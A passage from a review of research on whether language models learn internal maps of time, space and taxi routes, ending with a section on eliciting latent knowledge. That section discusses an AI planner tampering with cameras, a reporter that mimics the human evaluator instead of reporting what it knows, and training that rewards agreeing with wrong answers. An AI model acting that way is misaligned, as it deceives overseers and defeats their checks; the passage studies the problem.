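So far, the circle of months could depend on phrases that mention two months together, such as "from June to August". To test this, Karkada and colleagues built the table for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia and set all 144 month-to-month entries to zero, as if months appeared together no more or less often than chance. They then made vectors of 1,000 numbers from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the entries that had been deleted. (They left "May" out when choosing the axes for the plot, because it is also a verb.)

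The information could still be recovered from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Months with similar associations get similar vectors, even if the table records nothing about how the months relate to each other. In a smaller test, the 12 months and only ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough, because their use does not vary with the seasons.

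The researchers used the known order of the months to identify seasonal words, so the small test shows that a few well-chosen words contain enough information, but not that a learning method would find them. The test with 25,000 words does not have this problem.

The deletion also removed less than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but the experiment changed only the table, not the text. A sentence such as "The beach is open from June to August" no longer linked June to August, but it still linked both months to "beach". Removing the sentence would have removed those links too.

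In static vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", even after researchers remove all sentences that pair such words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a similar theory in which words have yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, instead of positions in time or space.

### Why the circle survives

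Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a latent variable, something that affects the text without appearing in the table. Here it is the time of year, *t*. (The approach has a precedent in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015).) Each seasonal word *i* is most common at its own time of year, $t_i$:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

The function *g* is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. Once the time of year is fixed, the model assumes that words appear independently of each other. Averaging over the whole year then gives

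$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

where *K* depends only on the time between the two words' peaks. So the model does not need to assume that association depends on distance, because this follows from the shared influence of the seasons.

Suppose "December" and "ski" are each 50% more common than usual in the winter half of the year and 50% less common in the summer half. They appear together at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the chance rate in winter and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times in summer, for an average of 1.25 times over the year. If "beach" has the reverse pattern, "December" and "beach" appear together at 0.75 times the chance rate. The season alone produces both results, and no sentence has to mention it.

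The four-season example shows why deletion does so little damage. Set all 16 entries between seasons to zero, then add helper words that each have the same associations as one of the seasons. "Snow", for instance, has an entry of 1 with winter, 0.4 with spring and autumn, and 0.1 with summer. The three strongest patterns now give the following circles:

| Helper words per season | Radius of the seasons' circle | Share of original radius |
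|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 99% |

A season's position is a weighted sum of its associations with every word in the table, so a few missing entries matter less as more words contribute to the sum. In the Wikipedia experiment, 144 of the 625 million entries were deleted.

Two standard theorems make the argument general. Weyl's theorem limits how far a change in the table can shift the eigenvalues. The Davis–Kahan theorem implies that the eigenvectors barely turn if the change is small compared with the gaps between eigenvalues. In the latent-variable model, these gaps grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion stays the same size.

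The recovery also depends on compression, because the vectors keep only the strongest patterns and drop the fine detail that encodes the deletion. All the patterns together, with their signs, would reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros.

Karkada and colleagues expect the same argument to apply to geography, but they did not delete entries between places. Jones had earlier found that traditional word-association models needed city names to appear together, which suggests that maps may be harder to recover than months. Seasonal words are common in ordinary writing, but fewer words may reveal whether a city is in Ohio or Indiana.

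### Hierarchies and chords

Distance can also mean the number of steps between two categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the theory to "is a" relations, such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". These relations form a tree, and words that are closer in the tree tend to appear together more often. From this, they prove that the strongest patterns separate the broadest branches and weaker ones separate finer branches. In their example, one pattern divides plants from animals, and the next two divide birds from fish and flowers from trees.

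They found this order in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. Gemma's vectors are fixed for each token, so they are closer to static embeddings than to hidden states. Still, the result may help explain the evidence on places. If writers associate places mainly by continent, then by country and then by region, the strongest patterns will separate countries well but contain little information about positions within them. Barenholtz found roughly this in static vectors.

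Storan and colleagues generalized the theory to any symmetry, meaning any set of changes that leaves the table of associations the same. Examples include moving every month forward by one, shifting every chord by the same interval, and a mirror-like inversion that swaps major and minor chords. They counted which chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales and found that the two musical changes left the table roughly intact. The theory then predicts that the 24 major and minor chords form two interleaved circles. The strongest pair of patterns matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 is an exact match). The chords were in the order of the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, although the method used only counts of nearby chords.

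### Back to the night sky

Storan and colleagues also applied the theory to the hidden states from Berdnikov and Liokumovich's study of stars and constellations. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the eigenvectors should be spherical harmonics, which are waves on the surface of a sphere. The three slowest are the coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*, which produce the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. The theory predicts five faster waves next, then seven even faster ones.

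Five of the seven models showed roughly this order. In those five, the true angle between objects explained 40–58% of the variation in how similar their hidden states were. Mixtral was borderline at 24%, and gpt-oss-120b, which had also failed the original test, scored 7%.

This confirms more of the predicted shape but does not show what produced it. The harmonics appear whenever similarity depends on angle, whatever the cause. A model that computes which stars are close together from an internal star chart could produce the same pattern as one that has learned which stars writers mention together.

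To connect the pattern to text, Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books for ones in which objects close together in the sky also tended to appear close together on the page. They found four, totaling 131,000 tokens. Vectors for 39 objects, built only from counts in these books, matched the objects' true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for the hidden states of Mistral Large 2. Some success was likely because the books were chosen for this property. But simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, or about 4 to 8 million tokens, would be enough to match the model's accuracy. That is a tiny fraction of a large model's training data.

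Large models are trained on much more than star guides. In 17 million tokens of general Wikipedia text, the correlation between word association and position in the sky was only 0.01. One reason is that many star names have more common meanings. Algol is also a programming language, Peacock a bird, and Mimosa a plant. Simple counts over a mixed corpus would hide the signal from star guides, so a model has to separate the astronomical uses of these words from the others, which static word vectors cannot do.

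### What context adds

"May" shows the same problem on a smaller scale. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of months, "May" was out of place on the circle in every layer. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded through the layers. Their theorems describe fixed word vectors and do not explain this correction or why the sphere of stars nearly disappears when the prompt is not about nearness.

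In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how much of a model's processing depends on context. They calculated how strongly, on average, each type of token attends to each other type in the model's attention heads. These averages predicted how a token's average hidden state changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. Co-occurrence counts predicted these changes less well.

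They then replaced the attention in three Pythia models with its averages. Early in training, this did not make the models worse at predicting real text. It began to do so around the time that models learn to continue patterns from earlier in the prompt. Corpus averages therefore describe a model well early in training, but they miss a good deal of what a fully trained model does.

That leaves open whether the extra processing builds better maps or only selects the right meaning of a word. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied a cleaner case by training Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on the links between points in invented networks. The resulting vectors reflected distances across the whole network, even between points that never appeared together in training. A simple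 table of links would have fit the training data just as well, and the researchers could not fully explain why the Transformers learned more than the links.

However, Node2Vec, a much simpler method, produced an even clearer geometry from the same links. Transformers can evidently recover structure that no training example states, but so far this does not set them apart from simpler methods.

### How each view can claim the result

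The theory gives supporters of the word-association view a mechanism they lacked. Counts of word pairs are enough to produce circles, timelines and maps, so finding these shapes in a language model is not evidence of a special mechanism for time or space. Nava and Wyart likewise say that hierarchies need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

Supporters of the world-model view can point out that the vectors put the seasons in order. The time of year shapes text even when no one mentions it, so a method that recovers this order by compressing text has found part of what produced the text. This is close to what Gurnee and Tegmark propose. On this reading, word association is how a model learns about the world rather than an alternative to doing so.

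The deletion experiment also shows that recalling a stated relation is unnecessary, at least for static vectors and months. Language models may still rely on recall, since they were trained on many calendars and tables of coordinates, and Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model without that text.

The first two views agree about where the shapes come from, so cases where the associations are misleading would do more to settle their dispute than more examples of circles and spheres. The kinks at the world wars are one such case, because the wars changed how people write about those years but not how long the years were. If a language model's timeline had the same kinks, that would suggest it had inherited the word statistics. An evenly spaced timeline would suggest that the model had corrected them, although it might have done so just by reading the digits.

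## Whether models infer unstated structure in training and use it

Karkada and colleagues could delete the links between months from a table of word counts, but nobody can remove every trace of a fact from the trillions of words used to train a large language model. This makes it hard to tell whether such a model inferred a fact or was trained on text that states it. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing entities and writing all the training text about them, so they know exactly which facts the text leaves out.

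### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) random labels such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 further on statements about where each labeled city lies relative to others. One example put City 50337 about 11,800 kilometers from Santiago. No example named the hidden city or its country. Afterward, they asked the model which city each label stood for, without putting any training examples in the prompt or letting the model reason step by step.

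The researchers summarize the training data as distances, but about half of the 25,225 examples gave compass directions instead, such as that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometers to each distance before rounding to the nearest hundred, so the model could not simply match a figure from its earlier training text.

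The examples still contained enough information to find each city. One distance places it on a circle around a known city, a second narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually shows which is correct. With 500 known cities, the random errors largely cancel out. By a rough calculation, an ideal method could locate each hidden city to within about 10 kilometers.

Across ten training runs, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for a model that ignored the label and always named one of the five cities. The researchers also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat in the hidden city, using dishes from neighboring countries as the wrong options. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, although the new training text never mentioned food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

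The models probably inferred the city during training, not while answering. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training GPT-3.5 on them, it did no better than its baseline. If it could not combine examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to have recalled training examples and combined them while answering.

But the 56% comes from favorable cases. The prompt always said that the labels stood for real cities, and the researchers chose famous ones because tests with obscure ones failed. GPT-3.5 still made errors, apparently because well-known names outweighed the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

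Two of the paper's other tasks did not depend on existing knowledge of geography. In one, each training example was a single flip of a biased coin, and the researchers asked the models whether the coin landed on its favored side 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. All the models were more likely to answer 80% than 70%, but the tendency was stronger in those trained on an 80% coin. The researchers could use this difference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had therefore combined evidence from many examples, even though the half trained on a 70% coin favored the wrong answer.

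In the other task, the examples came from two hidden arithmetic rules, with no label such as "City 50337" for the rules. The models identified the rules poorly, though better than the baseline. This task is closer to ordinary text, which seldom labels the structure behind it.

A 2025 follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model trained on descriptions of chatbots could identify one from its replies. Researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no examples of their replies. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put replies in one of these styles in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked the model its name. GPT-4o successfully inferred only the name Pangolin, and examples of Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give the name Axolotl.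 The smaller GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three names.

These experiments show that language models can infer facts that no training example states, but not reliably. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where *Connecting the Dots* compared them.

### A map built from numbered cities

GPT-3.5's original training text contained a lot about Paris, so the model only had to match a new label to a familiar place. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) removed this advantage by training small Transformers from scratch. The training text covered 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a random number. Every line was a geometry question with its answer. For example, "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" means that the two cities are 76.9 degrees apart on a flat map.

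Two of the seven kinds of question asked for the area of a triangle or the perimeter of a shape formed by cities. For each of the other five, the table shows how a model that Park trained on only that kind arranged the cities in its hidden states.

| Task | Question | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A two-dimensional sheet |
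| Compass | In which of eight directions is one city from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Is a city inside the outline formed by others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | None, because the model did not learn the task |

A linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from every model except the crossing model. The simpler explanations for probe results on real names do not apply here, because a random number contains no clues in its spelling and no line states a coordinate. Park also sampled the cities for each question from the whole list, so which numbers appear together should reveal little about location. The information about location is in the answers, and counting word pairs would miss most of it.

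The probe can recover the same coordinates from cities arranged in threads or in a sheet, so its success hides large differences between models. When Park trained models on two or three tasks at once, their arrangements became more alike, even between models with no task in common. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognizable world map, visible in its principal components without a probe. It also learned the crossing task, which models trained on that task alone had not learned.

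This supports part of the world-model view. Predicting ordinary text involves many kinds of questions about a place, and one map that helps answer them all may be easier to learn than a separate arrangement for each.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on correct answers about them. If all the tasks use one map, training on one kind of question about Atlantis should help the model answer the others. Training on angles did help in this way. But after training on distances, the model could answer only distance questions about the new cities. When training combined distances with another task, the model did worse than after training on the better of the two tasks alone.

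The hidden states showed the same problem. Park fitted a probe to 4,000 real cities and applied it to the invented ones. The probe placed them fairly well when the extra training left out distances, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when the training included them. The mid-ocean location did not cause these errors, because a model trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city. Park suggests that distance training stored the new cities in parts of the hidden state that the other tasks do not use, but does not identify the mechanism.

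This seems to conflict with *Connecting the Dots*, where GPT-3.5 learned about a city mainly from distances and directions and could then answer questions about its food. The results probably differ because GPT-3.5 already represented that city, Paris, while the small model had to add a representation of Atlantis. A probe fitted to familiar entities may therefore fail on those the model learned about later, such as a newly founded company, even if the model answers some questions about them correctly.

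### What an intervention adds to a probe

A model might encode a perfect map without using it to answer questions. Suppose every hidden state contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, that both always equal the latitude of the place in the prompt. The model uses *a* to estimate how cold the place is and never uses *b*. A probe can recover latitude perfectly from either number, so probing on ordinary prompts can't show which one the model uses. Changing each number separately can, because the model's estimate changes only when *a* does.

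Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that something in the hidden state affects the output. If the intervention only makes the model's answers worse, that is weak evidence that the model uses the encoded location, since almost any large enough change would make them worse. The evidence is much stronger if the model gives a particular new answer that fits the edited location, and a random change of the same size has no such effect.

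When researchers shift a model's hidden state along a direction, that direction may not represent what they think it does. If a model associates northern places with words like "sleet", shifting a city's hidden state along a supposed "north" direction could make the model describe a colder climate without using an internal map.

### The taxi-route dispute

Vafa and colleagues (2024) obtained this stronger kind of evidence by training several Transformers from scratch on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. Their best model was trained on random walks through the streets, and 99% of the turns it produced were legal. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked like spaghetti, according to *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026). The model also did much worse when Vafa and colleagues forced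 it away from its destination three-quarters of the time. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Beckmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion by examining the random-walk model's hidden states. They averaged the layer 18 hidden states for each intersection, then matched new hidden states to the nearest average. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in their test routes.

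To check whether the model uses this information, they tried to move the taxi. They chose two intersections, *X* and *T*, that are each one turn from the destination but require different turns to reach it. When the taxi was at *X*, they changed the hidden state *h* at layer 11:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_T$ is the average hidden state for intersection *T* minus the average for all intersections, and $u_X$ is the same for *X*. If the model takes its position from this part of the hidden state, it should make the turn that would be correct at *T* after the edit. It made that turn in 93% of the 200 cases that Beckmann and colleagues used to choose the strength of the edit, compared with 8% with randomly chosen intersections and none without an edit. In a larger test, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

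The model also represents many of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection into the hidden state, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested. Another part of the hidden state tracks the direction of the destination. When they removed that part, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

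The researchers could also predict latitude and longitude from the intersections' vectors with an R² of 0.988, but did not show that the model uses these coordinates. Moving the taxi replaces one intersection with another, so it shows that the model uses the intersection's identity, but not necessarily its position on a map.

### Why a good map can produce bad routes

The model represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its hidden state, so their signals overlap. When the taxi has already driven a long way but is still far from its destination, which was rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. Another intersection's signal can then become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. In many such mix-ups the model still chooses a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors.

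A model's hidden states can indicate the correct intersection even when the model fails a test for a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues took two routes that end at the same intersection and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. It often did not, which seemed to show directly that it had no coherent map. But Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 such pairs and found that the hidden states indicated the correct intersection after both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, as the continuations grew long and unusual.

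As a further check, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. The table shows the results and those for models trained on shortest routes.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with noise | Random walks | Random walks, signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | – |
| Routes without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% | 97.3% |
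| Destinations reached despite forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 71.9% |

Strengthening the signal eliminated about two-thirds of the routes with illegal turns but only about a quarter of the failures after detours. Either the correction was too weak, or losing track of position is only part of the problem.

The two studies agree on how the models behave but disagree on what to conclude about the random-walk model from the bad routes. The newer study has better evidence on this question because it examined the model's internals and changed the position represented there. A map reconstructed from routes reflects both errors in the model's internal map and errors in how the model uses it.

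The original conclusion largely stands for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in these two models, although both track the direction of the destination. Model size does not explain the difference from the random-walk model, because the model trained on noisy shortest routes is just as large. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, so they may leave much of the street network poorly covered.

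### Moving cities inside a language model

The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is much less clear. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to change where GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, places real cities. They fitted a probe for latitude and longitude, then repeatedly adjusted a city's hidden state at layer 12 to reduce the probe's error:

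$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

Here *L* is the distance between the location the probe predicts and the true one. After 80 steps, the model completed a prompt saying that the city "is located in the country of". Moving the encoded location closer to the truth raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The model started out wrong on about half the cities, since its accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points on the way to zero. It had plenty of room to improve, yet giving it a more accurate location hardly helped. Chen and colleagues suspect that the gain was tiny because the model was already performing close to its limit, but the probe may instead have found a location that the model barely uses to name the country.

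The collapse in the other direction is also weak evidence. The reversed adjustment has no natural end point, so 80 steps could push a hidden state far outside the range the network normally handles. In a related experiment, random noise had no effect on accuracy. Random noise of the same size would be the right comparison for the sentence test too.

In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues edited the model's internal representation of Tokyo's location to match that of Buenos Aires. They had trained a classifier to identify a city's country from the model's last layer. After the edit, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but its answer was still Japan. Scores shifted across whole regions, which suggests that later layers process the edited location sensibly. However, the scores came from the added classifier, not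 the model's own next-word prediction.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models (2025)* reports larger effects for the relative positions of objects. The researchers edited positions in a three-dimensional space they had found in the hidden states, then checked whether the model's answers changed to match. The edits succeeded in all 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind". In a true three-dimensional space, "in front" and "behind" are opposite directions along one axis, so edits should work about equally well both ways. The low success rate for "behind" suggests that the model handles at least this relation differently, although the model may just be biased against answering "behind".

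### Neurons that follow place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights closely match the directions their probes had found. Unlike a probe, a neuron is part of the model and develops without any labeled coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, they found a neuron whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

The researchers changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book by fixing this neuron's activation. They ran the same test on nine random neurons from the same layer for comparison. The result is a specific change in the model's output, but three works are a small sample.

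They also set neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places in the text where its predictions worsened most. For one neuron that tracks location, these were mostly about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For another, they included sentences about the oldest cities or highest mountain in Europe. Climate depends on location, so the model seems to use information about location for more than naming places.

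For two neurons that track time, the ten most affected passages were mostly titles of songs and albums, not dates. These neurons may respond to something like the style or fame of an era. Because the lists include only the most affected passages, they provide little evidence of how important the neurons are to the model overall.

Models do not appear to need a map to recall some facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one well-known entity, using 200 people, countries, cities and other popular subjects. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama removed most of the model's ability to recall facts about him but left its recall of facts about Donald Trump almost intact. The method was this selective for 131 of the 200 entities.

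They also replaced an entity's name with "X" and activated the entity's neuron. On questions the model could normally answer, the correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. In this model, a single neuron can give access to many stored facts about an entity, as the recall view would predict, though the effects were weaker in other models. Nearly all the neurons were in the first six layers, which fits the idea that a model first identifies the entity and then retrieves facts about it.

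### Steering along a curve

Most interventions move a hidden state in a straight line, but months and weekdays form a loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the center, where no day stands out. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether following the loop works better.

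They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared two routes from one day to another:

$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the average hidden states for the two days, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their positions along the curve, and *s* converts a position on the curve into a hidden state. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, each formula moves from the first day to the second.

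The model's answer shifted from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that are not adjacent along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answers deviated from those the model gives without an edit. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched for hidden states that would make the answers change in order, and the resulting paths were closer to the curve than a straight line was.

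The order of the days in the hidden state therefore affects the answers. But the model has only four layers left after layer 28, and each average is taken over hidden states with the same correct answer. So the edits may change an answer the model has already computed, without changing any representation of the calendar it used to get there.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a map-like five-by-five grid, with an arbitrary word assigned to each square. The model learned the grid from a long random walk through these words in its prompt. By moving along a curved surface, the researchers could change the row without changing the column, or the reverse. One would want this kind of control over latitude and longitude, but here all the evidence for the map was in the prompt.

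The result may help explain why editing models' representations of real locations has had small effects. If models represent places on a curved surface, as the studies of stars and cities suggest, moving a hidden state in a straight line from Tokyo to Buenos Aires could produce states that correspond to no place.

### From small worlds to ordinary text

The small-world experiments show that training a Transformer to predict text can produce a map that no training example states, and that the trained model can use information about its current position. They don't show that Llama or GPT learned maps in the same way. The training text also matters a great deal, since taxi models of the same size, trained on the same streets, gave very different results for random walks and noisy shortest routes.

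Ordinary text differs from these worlds in ways that could make models less likely to learn a map. Every answer in Park's data depends on exact positions, whereas most sentences about Lyon depend only on its being a French city. Barenholtz found that country membership accounts for most of what probes recover about places. *Connecting the Dots* points out that the many irrelevant documents in ordinary training text could make inference harder, but that their variety could make it easier.

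A model can also have a representation and not use it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others in which language models learned representations from a prompt but sometimes failed to use them when needed.

A version of the taxi experiment on an ordinary language model would narrow the gap. Researchers could change only the part of the model's hidden state for Lyon that encodes location, so that it places the city in northern Japan, and then ask about the city's climate, time zone, nearest large city and distance to Seoul. A model that uses a map should change all four answers to fit the new location. If it uses a country label, it might name Japan but give answers that fit Okinawa as well as Hokkaido.

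## What this means for getting models to report what they know

A model can have an accurate internal map, use it, and still give people wrong answers. Buckmann and colleagues' probes were more accurate than the model's own answers for most economic statistics, but for star positions the answers were far more precise than the probes. People can only find out which to trust by checking against known answers, so where they cannot check, they need some other reason to believe what a model reports.

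### The vault and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions leading to footage people like. Some of those actions could involve tampering with the cameras. The footage wouldn't reveal the tampering, but the prediction model may represent it, since it has to predict what the cameras will show afterward. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report such facts.

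The standard example is a vault that contains a diamond. Developers add a reporter, a component that reads the prediction model's hidden states and answers questions in plain language. They train it on cases where people can check the answers and hope it stays accurate elsewhere. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the prediction model represents into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching footage of the vault would believe and answers with that. The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

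| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two rows reliably, but the reporters give different answers only in the third. A linear probe is a very simple reporter, so it has the same problem.

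Developers could stage thefts that fool an observer, then train the reporter on the correct labels. But the reporter might learn to simulate someone who knows about the staged thefts, and it would still be wrong about tricks nobody thought of. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Christiano and colleagues did this work, suspected in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that better data alone would not be enough, and expected that training would also have to depend on the model's internal structure.

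The contest drew 197 proposals in early 2022, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. One prizewinning idea was to penalize a reporter for changing its answer sharply when the prediction model's hidden state has barely changed. Suppose a thief hides each theft behind a screen showing the diamond, and raises the screen faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the camera misses it going up. A direct translator reports a theft on both the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator reports a theft on the ninth but not the tenth. The penalty would favor the direct translator, unless the prediction model stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning, so honest answers would change sharply too. The center wanted a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it found one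 plausible counterexample.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

$$P_{\text{model}}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge P_{\text{model}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations})$$

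Suppose an evaluator grades every training answer correctly but would make mistakes in other situations. If training selects only for good performance on the training cases, it may produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator instead makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable model will simulate the evaluator.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show that dishonesty is likely. Real training may favor one of two equally successful solutions, for instance because it is simpler. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use the model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues recommend exploring. They assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which is reasonable for latitude, but an advanced model might use concepts that people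 lack.

Other researchers try to change what the model learns from imperfect feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how easily each evaluator could be swayed, then asked it to answer for an evaluator who could not be swayed. The task was to check users' answers to one-digit additions, and the feedback partly rewarded agreeing with wrong ones. The model accepted 22% of wrong answers on average, compared with 48% after the same training without the evaluator descriptions. The method failed in three of the nine training runs. People can check one-digit sums, so the experiment did not test the cases that make ELK hard.

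### Correct answers that a model never gives

Before trying to elicit hidden knowledge, one would like to know how much of it there is. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure it in *Inside-Out*. For each question *q*, they list plausible answers and form every possible pair of a correct answer *a* and a wrong one *ã*. A scoring method *S* then gets credit for each pair in which it puts the correct answer higher:

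$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

An external score can use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score can also use hidden states. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* over many questions than every external score.

The team tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. Their internal score came from a linear classifier, trained on other questions, that takes as input the model's hidden state for a question and a proposed answer. They compared it with three external scores: the probability the model assigned to the answer, the same probability adjusted for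 length, and the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives some of Gemma's scores.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
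| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the internal score ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Still, it rates even "Volvo Buses" as slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

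The internal score had a higher *K* than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of "True", so these models can recognize correct answers they are unlikely to produce.

In 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is more likely to happen by chance when there are fewer different wrong answers. With four, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put the added correct answer first one time in five. Most questions probably had many more, which would make chance a poor explanation.

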